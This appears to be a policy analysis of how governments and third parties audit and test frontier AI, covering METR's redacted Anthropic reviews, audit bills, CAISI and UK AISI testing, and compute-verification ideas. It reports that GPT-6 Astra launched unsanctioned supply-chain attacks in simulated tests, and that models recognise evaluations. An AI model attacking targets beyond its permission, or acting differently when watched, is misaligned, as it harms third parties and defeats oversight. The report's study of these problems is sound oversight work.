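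METR's public assessment has a different gap, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

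The pace of AI progress would matter to a legislature planning a law. Three years' worth of progress takes about 28 months at 1.3 times the old pace and 12 months at three times. A law that takes two years to pass would be in time in the first case and a year late in the second. METR's staff have seen evidence that might help show which case is more likely, but a legislator can only ask for their opinion.

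Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

Most of the redacted evidence concerned what Anthropic knew about its own progress, which outsiders cannot learn by testing a released model. The redactions therefore fell mainly on the subject the public already knew least about. The October review had no redactions, but METR had also seen much less material for it.

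### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose METR and sets the terms of its access, but does not pay it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts only access and free model use from the companies it works with. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

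Critics see other kinds of dependence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw. For instance, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

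Gyges also rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors represent a government with legal powers, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

The threat of withdrawal can affect even an auditor that takes no money. Suppose an auditor expects benefits worth 2 units a year from a company for ten years, in fees or research data, and would lose all 20 units by reporting a serious fault. If it hides the fault and somebody else exposes it, it loses 100 units through damage to its reputation. If the probability of exposure is d, hiding the fault leads to an average loss of 100d, so the auditor does better by reporting only if d is above 20%. Redactions lower d because they leave outsiders with less evidence to catch a lenient auditor. A law that stopped companies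 from dismissing their auditors would instead reduce the loss from reporting.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for raising d. Cotra, who has analysed pretraining data for METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can get away with hiring a friendly one. METR did not fully meet this standard even in its report on the Hugging Face attack, where it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

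So far METR has not behaved like a captive auditor. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic later widened its access. But in May, October and November METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low, so none of these reviews tested how Anthropic would respond if its auditor found the risk was high.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies, any of which could withdraw partway through for any reason. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR pointed this out only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR kept control of the final text. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

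### A small profession without agreed standards

METR's November assessment took two and a half people about eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of work, to study one question at one company. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Auditing each of them on four such questions a year would take about 550 weeks of work, or about a dozen full-time staff. Placing six people inside each company, as at Anthropic, would take 30 people.

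These numbers are small compared with METR's funding, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Suitable people are harder to find, because those who understand frontier models best have often worked at the companies or have friends there. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having more evaluators would make it easier to compare judgments if Anthropic let more than one of them study the same question.

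Auditors also become targets because they hold several companies' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

Independent audits also face scientific problems. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. At the time, doubts remained about the field's methods and independence. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might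 try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have outside teams investigate open questions and produce new evidence, which could later be used to develop standards.

The November assessment was close to what Cotra has in mind, since it investigated how fast Anthropic was moving rather than checking whether it had kept its promises. Some promises are easier to check, such as a promise that staff will review alerts from a monitoring system within a stated time. If the auditors hired under the accord checked only promises like these, companies could pass while the larger dangers went unexamined. METR also acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game them.

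### Bills that would make audits compulsory

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, names three sponsors from each party, led by Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the bill on July 23, seven weeks after publishing the much longer draft it came from, the Great American AI Act.

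The bill would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that calls the bill unusually promising. The government could then act on a bad finding itself, whereas METR can only publish its conclusions and hope that the company, its customers or a legislator will act on them. Because the power to suspend covers development, it could also apply to a model that the company uses only internally.

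The federal framework would take precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. California's proposal for independent testing throughout a model's development needs new legislation, so the federal bill could block it. Whether Illinois's audit requirement would survive depends on which laws count as new.

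The longer draft would override more state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because of how much state law it would override. A federal audit requirement gives a government more information only if it is stronger than the state duties it replaces.

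Supporters disagree with some other advocates of oversight about who should do the audits. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom says he wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could lower prices and attract more people to the field. But if companies choose their own verifiers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Making verifiers pay when they miss a serious fault would counter this, but only for faults that are eventually discovered.

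The Institute for Security and Technology raises the possibility that governments could assess AI developers instead of private assessors. It thinks government teams could be faster and more independent, since private assessors would have to build a profession from scratch and there are only about five frontier labs to examine. It also argues that companies' other obligations would have little effect unless the companies were liable for severe harm.

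By early December the proposals also included a revised version of FRONTIER from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a draft SAFE AI Act. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, which is closer to Amodei's comparison with banks than METR's present arrangement is. The evaluators could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment, and a company could not end their access because it disliked a finding. They would still need the technical skill to know what to ask for, and after years inside a company they may come to share its view of the risks.

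### Whether compulsory audits favour large companies

OpenAI supports mandatory audits. Critics say such rules entrench the largest companies, because an audit costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Suppose an audit costs $5 million, including the company's staff time. A developer with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on the audit, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. A large company's support for audits therefore does not show whether it thinks they make AI safer, wants to burden its competitors, or both.

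A revenue threshold can limit the problem. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, the draft Great American AI Act counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. This would have exempted most start-ups, though it had the same loophole as California's revenue test.

A federal law could also fund audits with fees on developers, similar to those New York charges large developers. If the fees rose with revenue, small developers would pay little. The government could assign the auditors so that no company could choose one for its leniency.

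## Testing by government institutes

METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as the company agrees, and officials learn only what METR is free to publish. A government that tests a model itself gets the results directly and can use classified knowledge that private auditors lack. But in the United States and Britain, government testers also need the developer's permission.

### From agreement to result

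CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. These new agreements provide for tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier company had signed up, but Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

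Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none. This lets testers see what someone could do with a stolen model or after a successful jailbreak. To find out how hard the model is to jailbreak, testers need the version that customers will use. For example, officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

The time available for testing depends on when the developer hands over the model. Order 14409 lets companies give the US government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it.

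UK AISI mainly studies hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards and influence on people, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). CAISI concentrates on national security. Specialists from other agencies can join its evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

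Testers then share their findings with the developer, which can fix problems before release. NIST calls these fixes "voluntary product improvements". Neither institute can order a company to fix a model or stop its release, so a developer may receive an alarming result and release the model anyway.

The public may learn little about this testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It can hardly publish the details of a classified test, and a developer is unlikely to welcome a public report on a model it has not announced. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

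CAISI needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. It has examined a DeepSeek model and, according to JBizNews, found it behind American competitors in security, efficiency and accuracy. But only the developers of the most capable American models can supply unreleased versions or remove the safeguards.

### Britain's hardest hacking test

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its most difficult cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone.

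The AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy cyber range because models had caught up with an easier one, The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), describes a business network whose design had been through a security review. To succeed, a model had to find a weakness the designers had not intended and exploit it without human help.

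The institute ran three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds at this task, but not that it always does. If the runs were independent, a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

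GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards were also off. The test therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company, though it does show what a thief might do with a stolen copy. In response to the result, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

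The comparison between models may be more useful to a government than the headline result. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra was public by late September. In less than three months, the company's released models went from failing every run to completing every one that was not interrupted. Officials who had tested only the July model would have had badly outdated results by October. The public got these results about nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, although British officials may have seen them sooner.

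The Zero Energy range may already be too easy to measure the next advance. Once a model completes it every time, a later model can improve only on speed or cost, so the institute needs an even harder range.

### Would the model attack without permission?

UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before OpenAI released it. The researchers gave the model a hacking exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise, as models had done in the institute's tests in July. This time they simulated everything with Petri, a tool that uses language models to imitate computer systems, so none of GPT-6 Astra's commands could reach a real target.

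GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. The institute turned off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

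A company's customers could not easily make this kind of finding themselves. OpenAI still released the model, and the institute published its results on September 28.

Simulation makes testing safer but somewhat less realistic. Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

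### What a test before release can miss

A test just before release comes too late to reduce risks from internal deployment. It shows what the model can do, but not what it has already done on the company's systems, unless the company also hands over its logs. CAISI's evaluations of models that remained unreleased show that testing can start before a launch is near, but the company still decides when it starts.

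Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how much the institute has prepared. Twelve consecutive runs of Zero Energy would take about 64 hours at the fastest recorded pace, and less than six days at half that pace. Building the range takes longer, and the institute worked on its harder ranges over several months. An institute that already has a suitable test can work quickly, but one that discovers an unfamiliar ability has little time to design a new test before release. If a rushed test misses more of the dangerous models, it can lose most of its value.

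Making testing voluntary causes a similar loss. The test in the earlier worked example caught 80% of dangerous models. If the developers of half the dangerous models refuse to take part, the government catches only 40%. If it also leaves untested models alone, the testing programme is worth about 2.3 units instead of 5.8. Officials could treat a refusal as a sign of danger, but companies also refuse for other reasons, such as a request from another government.

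A developer can also change a model after the test. New safeguards might make it safer, but a new tool or further training might give it abilities that the testers never saw. CAISI's agreements allow it to assess models after release, but such a small office would struggle to test five companies' models repeatedly.

### Who the American testers answer to

CAISI's place in the government raises a different problem. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8, 2026, two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The officials would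 report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

The two accounts are consistent, although both rely on unnamed sources and neither shows that anyone has changed a test result. Critics fear that the White House could now alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and both could happen. An official who reports to the White House can warn the president quickly, but may find it harder to deliver a warning the president does not want.

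CAISI was never fully separate from political decisions because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A company disputing such an order would benefit from a test by people who do not work for the officials who issued it. Congress would benefit too, since it has no comparable testers of its own.

Unstable leadership makes it harder for CAISI to resist pressure. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. No law protects the director's position or the centre's existence. Several lawmakers have drafted bills to give the centre a legal basis, but none had passed by May.

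CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety. The government's road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI runs the equivalent tests on AI, but the public no longer sees the results, and they don't lead to national standards.

If CAISI has stopped publishing altogether, its silence does not distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, so outsiders cannot apply Milgrom's theory and assume the worst about a model with no published results. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek lagged behind is also of little help in judging its independence, because the finding suited an administration that wants to show that the United States leads in AI. A better test would be whether CAISI could publish an equally unfavourable report on an American model. A law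 could require CAISI to publish unclassified results, so that officials could not quietly stop publishing them.

### Which government goes first

Access to models is unequal among governments, as well as between governments and companies. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

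This suggests a possible reason for Anthropic's refusal to give UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The company had said that it was initially limiting the model to US organisations and working with the US government to expand access. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) concludes that Anthropic appeared to have followed the American request. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on September 22, so British testers could no longer examine them before release.

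A senior US official called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either US agencies finished with that model early enough to give the institute time to test it, or they did not apply the policy to it.

Even a request to wait can leave an ally too little time to test. Suppose a developer allows 30 days for government tests, and the American and British teams each need 20. If they work at the same time, both can finish. If the British team has to wait for the American team to finish, it has at most ten days, and none if the Americans use all 30.

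#### The case for testing at home first

American officials' stated reason was that they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable aim for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because defenders need time to fix the flaws before more people can exploit them. Each additional institution that holds a model without safeguards is also another place from which it could be stolen or escape. UK AISI's July incident illustrated this danger, though the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how it has since improved its containment and monitoring.

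The risk of theft is a weaker reason to withhold models from government testers if the companies are also easy to steal from. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from UK AISI removes only a small part of the risk.

Delay also harms allies. British hospitals, banks and government offices use much of the same software as American ones, so attackers who can use a model against American networks can also use it against British ones. If the United States alone has advance warning, its networks may be ready on the day of release while Britain's are not. Delay also harms the United States, because the better-funded UK AISI might find a danger that the American testers missed.

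#### How Britain got its access back

Britain seems to have objected mostly in private. The United States restored access after behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

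The reported reversal came 17 days after news of the request. The reversal gave Britain no legal right to test models, so another dispute could end its access just as quickly. The two governments already disagreed about regulation. Narayan was preparing to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump wanted them largely to do so. Britain also planned to make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Those reports would come from the victims, so Britain would not need permission from Washington or an AI company to collect them.

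The American government had been taking more control over access to frontier models for some time. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest ones (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official said the government did not approve private companies' releases. Both statements can be true, since a government can allow a release while influencing who gets the model first.

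#### What other governments can see

The EU has a legal power to evaluate models, but that power may not cover unreleased ones. Britain may see a model earlier, but its access depends on the company's goodwill and can end at any time.

| Government | Basis for testing or information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements and Order 14409 | Companies can refuse |
| Britain | Voluntary access | Companies can refuse, and Washington can ask them to |
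| European Union | Legal powers under the AI Act | Doubtful before a model reaches the European market |
| Australia | Agreement to share findings with UK AISI | Depends partly on what Britain is allowed to test |

Some countries try to reduce the information gap through partnerships. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its Australian counterpart agreed to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings. In June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. These partnerships can give expertise to countries that could not afford a large testing institute. But Britain can only pass on findings from models it has tested, so an American decision to exclude UK AISI from testing could also leave Australia knowing less.

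## Sharing information without helping rivals

When American officials asked companies to keep new models from British testers, they were acting on a common worry that whatever a company discloses may reach a rival state. Spies can hack a regulator's computers or recruit one of its inspectors. Chatham House notes that developers have strong security reasons to avoid disclosing vulnerabilities. If the worry is right, even a reporting rule that requires only one email every few months could do harm, because a leaked report might help China catch up, which would add to R, the harm from falling behind.

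### What a leak would cost

The damage depends on what leaks, so different information suits different audiences.

| Information | What a rival gains from a leak | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Very little | The public |
| Incident facts | Little once the victim has fixed the flaw, but a way in before then | The victim and a confidential government office, then the public |
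| Capability results | An idea of what is possible and how far ahead the leader is | A confidential government office, with a summary for the public |
| Training methods | A cheaper way to build an equally good model | An inspector who reports only whether the company kept a rule |
| Model weights | The model itself | The same kind of inspector, working on the company's premises |

Companies already publish safety policies, and a Chinese developer that copied a good one would probably make everybody safer. Capability results are more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms when they announced the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, but every intelligence service still learned from the announcement that there were weaknesses to look for. A government office needs such results to judge the danger, while a summary is usually enough for the public until the model goes on sale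 and anyone can test it.

Training methods are more useful to a competitor than test scores. If a new technique cuts the computing power needed to train a model to a third, a rival that steals the technique can train a model that would previously have required three times as many chips as it owns.

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, does not need to train it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

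An inspector can check methods and weights without passing them on. METR's reviews of Anthropic worked partly this way, since METR published its conclusions while Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector may ask any question. Ten such answers can identify one value among 1,024, so an agency that kept asking whether a training run was above or below different sizes would soon learn its size. The rule should therefore fix the questions in advance.

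A confidential office can leak too, and this objection to sharing becomes stronger as companies improve their own security. Suppose spies have a 20% chance each year of stealing a secret from the company and a separate 2% chance of stealing it from the office. Sharing the secret raises the total risk from 20% to 21.6%. If the company's own risk were only 1%, sharing would roughly triple the total, to about 3%.

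The objection that disclosure helps rivals is weak against most existing disclosure rules. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, and EU regulators receive technical documents in confidence. A law that made companies publish their training methods would help rivals considerably, but none of the state laws requires this.

### Whether secrecy would have stopped distillation

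On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers.

The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

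Disclosure rules would have made almost no difference to distillation, which requires access to a model's answers. The American companies sell that access. Safety frameworks and incident reports don't contain enough of those answers to be useful. A published risk report might show a rival which model is worth copying, but the rival could find that out by trying the models.

A duty to report suspected large-scale distillation might have helped. Signs of distillation appear in usage logs, and each developer sees only its own. An agency could compare the companies' reports and notice customers or methods that appear in more than one. The four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers do not seem to include distillation.

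Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, Chinese developers closed much of the gap by using products that American companies sell, and withholding information from regulators would not have prevented it. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was just one of several factors, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much it contributed.

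The accusation may also widen the information gap. Customers cannot distil a model kept for internal use, so a company that fears copying has another reason to delay release.

### Inspectors who see too much

When states check on each other, the inspector may work for the rival. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons when an arms race costs both sides so much. A state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect.

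Their explanation is that someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

In their model, state B could arm in secret, and state A rewards B for not doing so. If we leave out a factor for discounting the future, B keeps the agreement when

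[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × r ≥ λG − k

Here r is the reward, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what B would gain from being armed, and k is the cost of an attempt. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

If λ = 0.1, G = 60 and k = 1, cheating brings B an expected gain of 5. Suppose the agreement saves the two states 10 in total by preventing an arms race. A might detect 20% of attempts with satellites and spies alone. B would then need a reward of 17.9, which is more than the agreement saves, so the two states would not reach a deal.

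Inspections that raise detection to 50% reduce the necessary reward to 9.1 and leave A with 0.9. But if the inspectors learn something worth more than 0.9 to A in a conflict, A does better to break the agreement and use what they learned. B can foresee this and will refuse to let them in. At 90% detection A keeps 4.5, so it has more to lose by breaking the agreement, but it probably also learns more from such thorough inspections.

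Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the war of 2003.

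Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep Germany militarily inferior. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the other side refuses inspections intrusive enough to reassure them. The trade-off does not always prevent agreement. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

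### What an inspector would count

AI poses a further problem because, unlike weapons such as warships, it has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma such technologies create for states, which want to limit military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. A data centre that could train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, so an inspector who finds the building learns little about what happens inside.

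Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The plan in *The Closing Window* would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Existing models could stay in use unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

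An inspector would start by counting chips, because the count limits how much training a site can do. The number of operations in a run equals

chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. A site where the inspector found 10,000 chips could not finish such a run between quarterly visits.

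#### What a state could hide

A count covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Smugglers leave no formal records, and a state that expected a ban might stockpile chips. Governments may also refuse to open military data centres, even when they contain nothing forbidden. A developer could split a training run among many small sites, each below the size that requires monitoring.

Better training methods make every hidden chip more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After one year, the 290-day run on 10,000 hidden chips would take 96 days at the low estimate and five days at the high one. That range is too wide to determine how many missing chips an agreement could allow.

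Chips are still much easier to find than models. A state can also hide a research programme, although Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier and that a government might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, because training leaves copies on many chips.

#### Tools that exist and tools that do not

| Method | What it could establish | Stage of development | What it might give away |
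|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power infrastructure and supply records | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Available | Little that a rival could not find out anyway |
| Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site | How many chips there are and whether anyone has altered them | Available if the host agrees | Layout and security of the site |
| Disconnecting chips in front of inspectors | That nobody is using them | Available, but it also stops useful work | Layout and security of the site |
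| Chips that report their location | Where each new chip is | Proposed for the next generation | Possibly the position of military sites |
| Monitoring that distinguishes training from ordinary use | Whether a site is running a banned training job | Prototypes and demonstrations | Possibly training methods or customers' data |
| Proof that a model no longer exists | That its owner kept no copy | Unsolved | Not yet known |

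Barnett wants governments to pay for research on monitoring built into chips, because existing tools would have to withstand attacks by a state. Until they do, the parties to an agreement could count and locate chips fairly well but would learn little about how they are used.

Large civilian data centres are the closest equivalent to the warships of the interwar period. They are too big to hide easily, and inspectors can roughly estimate their size without seeing any training methods. Counting chips also avoids the access to confidential models that Chatham House says China cannot accept. The comparison is limited because a warship's guns were visible, while two identical data centres could be doing completely different work.

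Counting new chips is easiest while a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, but that may not last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, American sales records will be a poorer guide to how much computing power it has, and verification will depend more on its cooperation.

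### Trading locations and capability updates

Barnett also proposes a smaller step that governments could take before they trust each other enough for inspections. The United States and China would tell each other where their major AI data centres are and send updates on what their internal models can do. This could lay the diplomatic groundwork for verification and help each government see whether the other is approaching a catastrophically dangerous system. The proposal is one paragraph long and does not specify what form the updates would take.

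Sharing data centre locations looks fairly safe, because the other side can check them from satellite images and probably knows most of them already. A list would be useful mainly because intelligence agencies that found a large data centre missing from it could ask about that specific site.

Updates on internal models are riskier because these are what each side knows least about. A Chinese update showing that Beijing was a month behind could tempt Washington to cut back on safety, as in the race models discussed earlier. If the two sides had already agreed on a pace, the same update would help Washington check that Beijing was keeping to it. Capability updates therefore make more sense once both sides have agreed how to respond to them.

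A country's statements about its own AI progress are hard to trust. A country that is ahead may understate its progress to avoid alarming its rival, and one that is behind may exaggerate it to look stronger. Nobody outside the country can rerun a test on a model that has not been released.

A narrower message might avoid some of these problems. The two governments could define a dangerous capability in advance, such as carrying out AI research without human help, and promise to tell each other when a domestic developer built a model that had it. This would reveal less than sharing scores regularly. But the other side would still learn that it had fallen behind, and would learn it when the news was most likely to provoke a race.

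Neither government could send reliable updates now, because it would first have to get the information from its own companies. The American review before release and China's registration rules don't require companies to report models that they use only internally. Barnett therefore wants governments to require domestic developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. Governments could also use outside audits and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

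Barnett argues for acting early on the grounds that nobody will recognise the point after which restraint becomes impossible. Governments that doubt the danger will find this less persuasive, and Barnett concedes that close monitoring of training is less useful to those willing to accept less assurance. But exchanging a list of data centres would be such a small burden that a government could justify it even if it thought the risk was fairly small.

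### Where the US and Chinese talks stand

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not announced any inspections or any exchange of data centre locations.

The current talks date from a summit in Beijing in May. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* attributes the interest in a dialogue mainly to Claude Mythos Preview. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that former officials think the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for American participation, but Coe and Vaynman would also cite it as the reason for Chinese reluctance.

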